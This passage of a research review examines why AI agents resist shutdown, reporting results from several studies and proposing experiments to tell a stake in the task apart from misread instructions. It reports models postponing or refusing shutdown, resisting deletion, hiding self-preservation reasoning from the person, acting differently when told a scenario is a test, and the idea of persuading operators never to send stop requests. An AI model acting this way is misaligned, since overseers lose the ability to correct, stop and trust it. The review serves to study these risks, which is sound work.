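"Refused" here includes postponing the shutdown or carrying on with the task. Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for genuine requests also tended to stop for fake ones. The signature check greatly helped most models. Fable 5's refusal rate on command-line tasks fell from 23% to zero, which suggests that much of its apparent resistance came from doubt about who was asking.

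Doubt doesn't explain every refusal, since 61% of the refusals in the developers' conversations came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. That looks like it had a stake in completing the task. But when another message said that the agent had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 took this as a reason to finish quickly, which looks more like a misreading.

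A separate AI model sorted the reasons models gave for refusing. On the command-line tasks, models called the request suspicious in 39% of refusals and put the task first in 22%. In the conversations, the figures were 21% and 26%. On bug fixes, models gave no reason for more than half of their refusals.

The models were most likely to stop when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the agent's changes. This was the only one of the six messages without an explicit order to stop. Incentives could explain the result, since unwanted work is worth nothing. But the message also withdrew the original instruction, so the models had nothing to misread. In the test without signatures, however, an order from a human overseer worked best.

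Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could score perfectly on their test by persuading its operators never to send a request. The test measures compliance with a request but not attempts to influence whether operators send one. It also covers only goals from the model's instructions, so it could miss a goal the model picked up in training.

### What a model stands to lose

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing incentives. It tested 15 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in simulated workplaces where a person gives the agent a decision that affects the agent itself. For example, an agent in a hospital pharmacy finds that its own dose checks are faulty, and reporting this will get it switched off. In some scenarios, then, the agent can influence whether anyone has a reason to stop it, which ShutdownMod leaves out.

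Across all the scenarios, the agents resisted in 26% of episodes, and in 70% of those the person didn't get the outcome they needed. Zhang and colleagues count even a protest followed by compliance as resistance. Resistance rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had rates near the low end, but newer models weren't always more compliant. Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted in 61% of episodes, though often by handing the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable.

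Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only about 1% of the signed requests in ShutdownMod. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a model that nearly always obeys an order to stop may behave quite differently when people leave the decision to it.

Zhang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in 12 of their scenarios. Three of these changes are directly relevant to the two readings. The table shows the share of episodes in which resistance blocked the outcome, then the share in which the agent resisted and gave each reason.

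| Version | Resistance blocked the outcome | Agent cited its own fate | Agent cited the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenarios | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces restrictions instead of deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| The work gets done without the agent | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| The person asks for each of the first steps | 17% | 10% | 6% |

The first two changes reduce what the agent would lose, and each mainly affects the reason for resisting that it targets. Restricting the agent instead of deleting it leaves it with more, while a reliable fallback works like insurance on the task. The third change makes the request clearer and reduces resistance about as much as the fallback does. So incentives and unclear requests both seem to explain some of the resistance.

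A model's stated reason for resisting shutdown may not be its real one. In 35 of the 79 episodes in which the model gpt-oss-120b resisted, its private reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of them. The models' behavior is better evidence. When Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of episodes. This rose to 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another pair of scenarios, agents protected ordinary software from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves. Much of what looks like self-preservation may therefore be concern for the work or for the people who rely on it.

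The effects also varied widely between models. Replacing deletion with restriction cut blocked outcomes by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, while none of the changes made much difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a payout that works for one model might do nothing for another.

Other experiments find that models respond more to practical gains than to dramatic language. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office tasks, some involving a planned shutdown. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it was useful and 0.5% if it wasn't. When the rules forbade it, telling the models that success was critical didn't change how often they took it. This is good evidence that usefulness matters when the rules stay the same, though most of the tasks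 weren't about shutdown.

The chance of getting caught may matter too, as it does to policyholders considering a false claim. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* found that raising the stated chance of an audit reduced harmful behaviour by 18 to 49 percentage points in three models facing deactivation. But telling one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, that the scenario was a test reduced harmful behaviour as much as a high chance of an audit did, so the model may have been responding to a hint about how to behave. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect from telling agents that an outsider would review their actions.

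### A promise to keep the weights

The AI company Anthropic has promised something like compensation for shutdown. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so keeping them makes it possible to run the model again. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but it does not promise to act on those preferences. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

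Anthropic had several reasons for promising to keep its models' weights, including research and the models' possible welfare. Another was safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. If the prospect of permanent deletion leads a model to resist, the promise should reduce what it stands to lose.

No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether models stop more readily after being told about this promise. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of restriction with deletion, but their restricted agent kept its data and could still do limited work, which is much more than a retired model gets when its weights are stored.

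The promise to store an agent's weights may also compensate for the wrong loss. A coding agent that wants to finish a repair gains nothing from having its weights stored, because the repair stays unfinished. Handing the repair to a colleague would compensate that agent better. *How to Count AIs* makes the related point that preserving something can persuade an agent to accept shutdown only if what survives shares the agent's goals. If each conversation has its own goals, keeping the weights doesn't preserve those goals.

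Even an agent that cares about its own survival might not count having its weights stored as survival. The essay *Model weight preservation* compares stored weights to a person's DNA. Few people would feel they had escaped death because somebody planned to create a new person from their DNA.

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström also doubts that the policy is a good answer to shutdown avoidance. *Model weight preservation* quotes his example of a model that turns out to be extremely dangerous after its release. Keeping its weights might be reckless, since someone could steal them. Anthropic could make an exception for such models, much as an insurer excludes arson, but the promise would then be least reliable for the models whose resistance would do the most harm.

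A promise also has no effect unless the recipient believes it. Molk's homeowners, similarly, may have acted on what they thought their insurance would pay. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested models that faced replacement by an updated version. According to a passage quoted below Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most still behaved harmfully after reading that the new model shared their goals, and some doubted that it did.

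### Separating the two readings

Researchers need to change what a model loses by stopping, while keeping the instructions the same, to tell whether it is responding to a stake in the task or misreading an instruction. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that a prompt stressing the importance of the task raised the share of risky choices by a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 8% to 46%. But the same prompt also included a warning that the model would become nothing once it was shut down, so the increase could come from the task's importance, the warning or the pressure to treat the mission as the highest priority.

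Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of the warehouse agent receive the same instruction to stop at noon. Half have 5 customer orders left to fill and half have 500, and nobody else will fill them if the agent stops. If the agent has a stake in the task, the copies with 500 orders left should resist more. If it just finds the instruction confusing, the number of orders shouldn't matter. Making the instruction clearer would be a weaker test, because resistance should fall under either explanation.

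The number of orders may also affect how the agent interprets the instruction. It might reason that no sensible manager would abandon 500 customers, so the message must be a mistake. The researchers could check this by asking other copies, in the same situations, what the operators want. If nearly all of them answer "stop" whether 5 or 500 orders remain, but the agents with 500 still resist more, misreading is a poor explanation. Zhang and colleagues came close to this experiment when they changed a single sentence to introduce a reliable fallback, but they didn't include such a check.

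The same method could test Anthropic's promise. Researchers would tell some copies of the agent that the company will keep their weights, others that a colleague will finish the orders, and others both. If only the news about the colleague changed how readily the agent stopped, the agent would have a stake in the work, not its own survival. A model that DReST training had made fully neutral should stop equally readily in every group.

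Researchers could also make stopping better for the task by telling the agent that if it stops, a faster system will take over and fill all 500 orders and 100 more. An agent that cares about the orders would then have a reason to get itself shut down, which a misread instruction wouldn't give it. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by telling agents that a better successor was ready, and found no significant change in how often resistance blocked the outcome. But they were looking for agents that avoided shutdown, so they couldn't tell from their scores whether an agent was trying to cause it.
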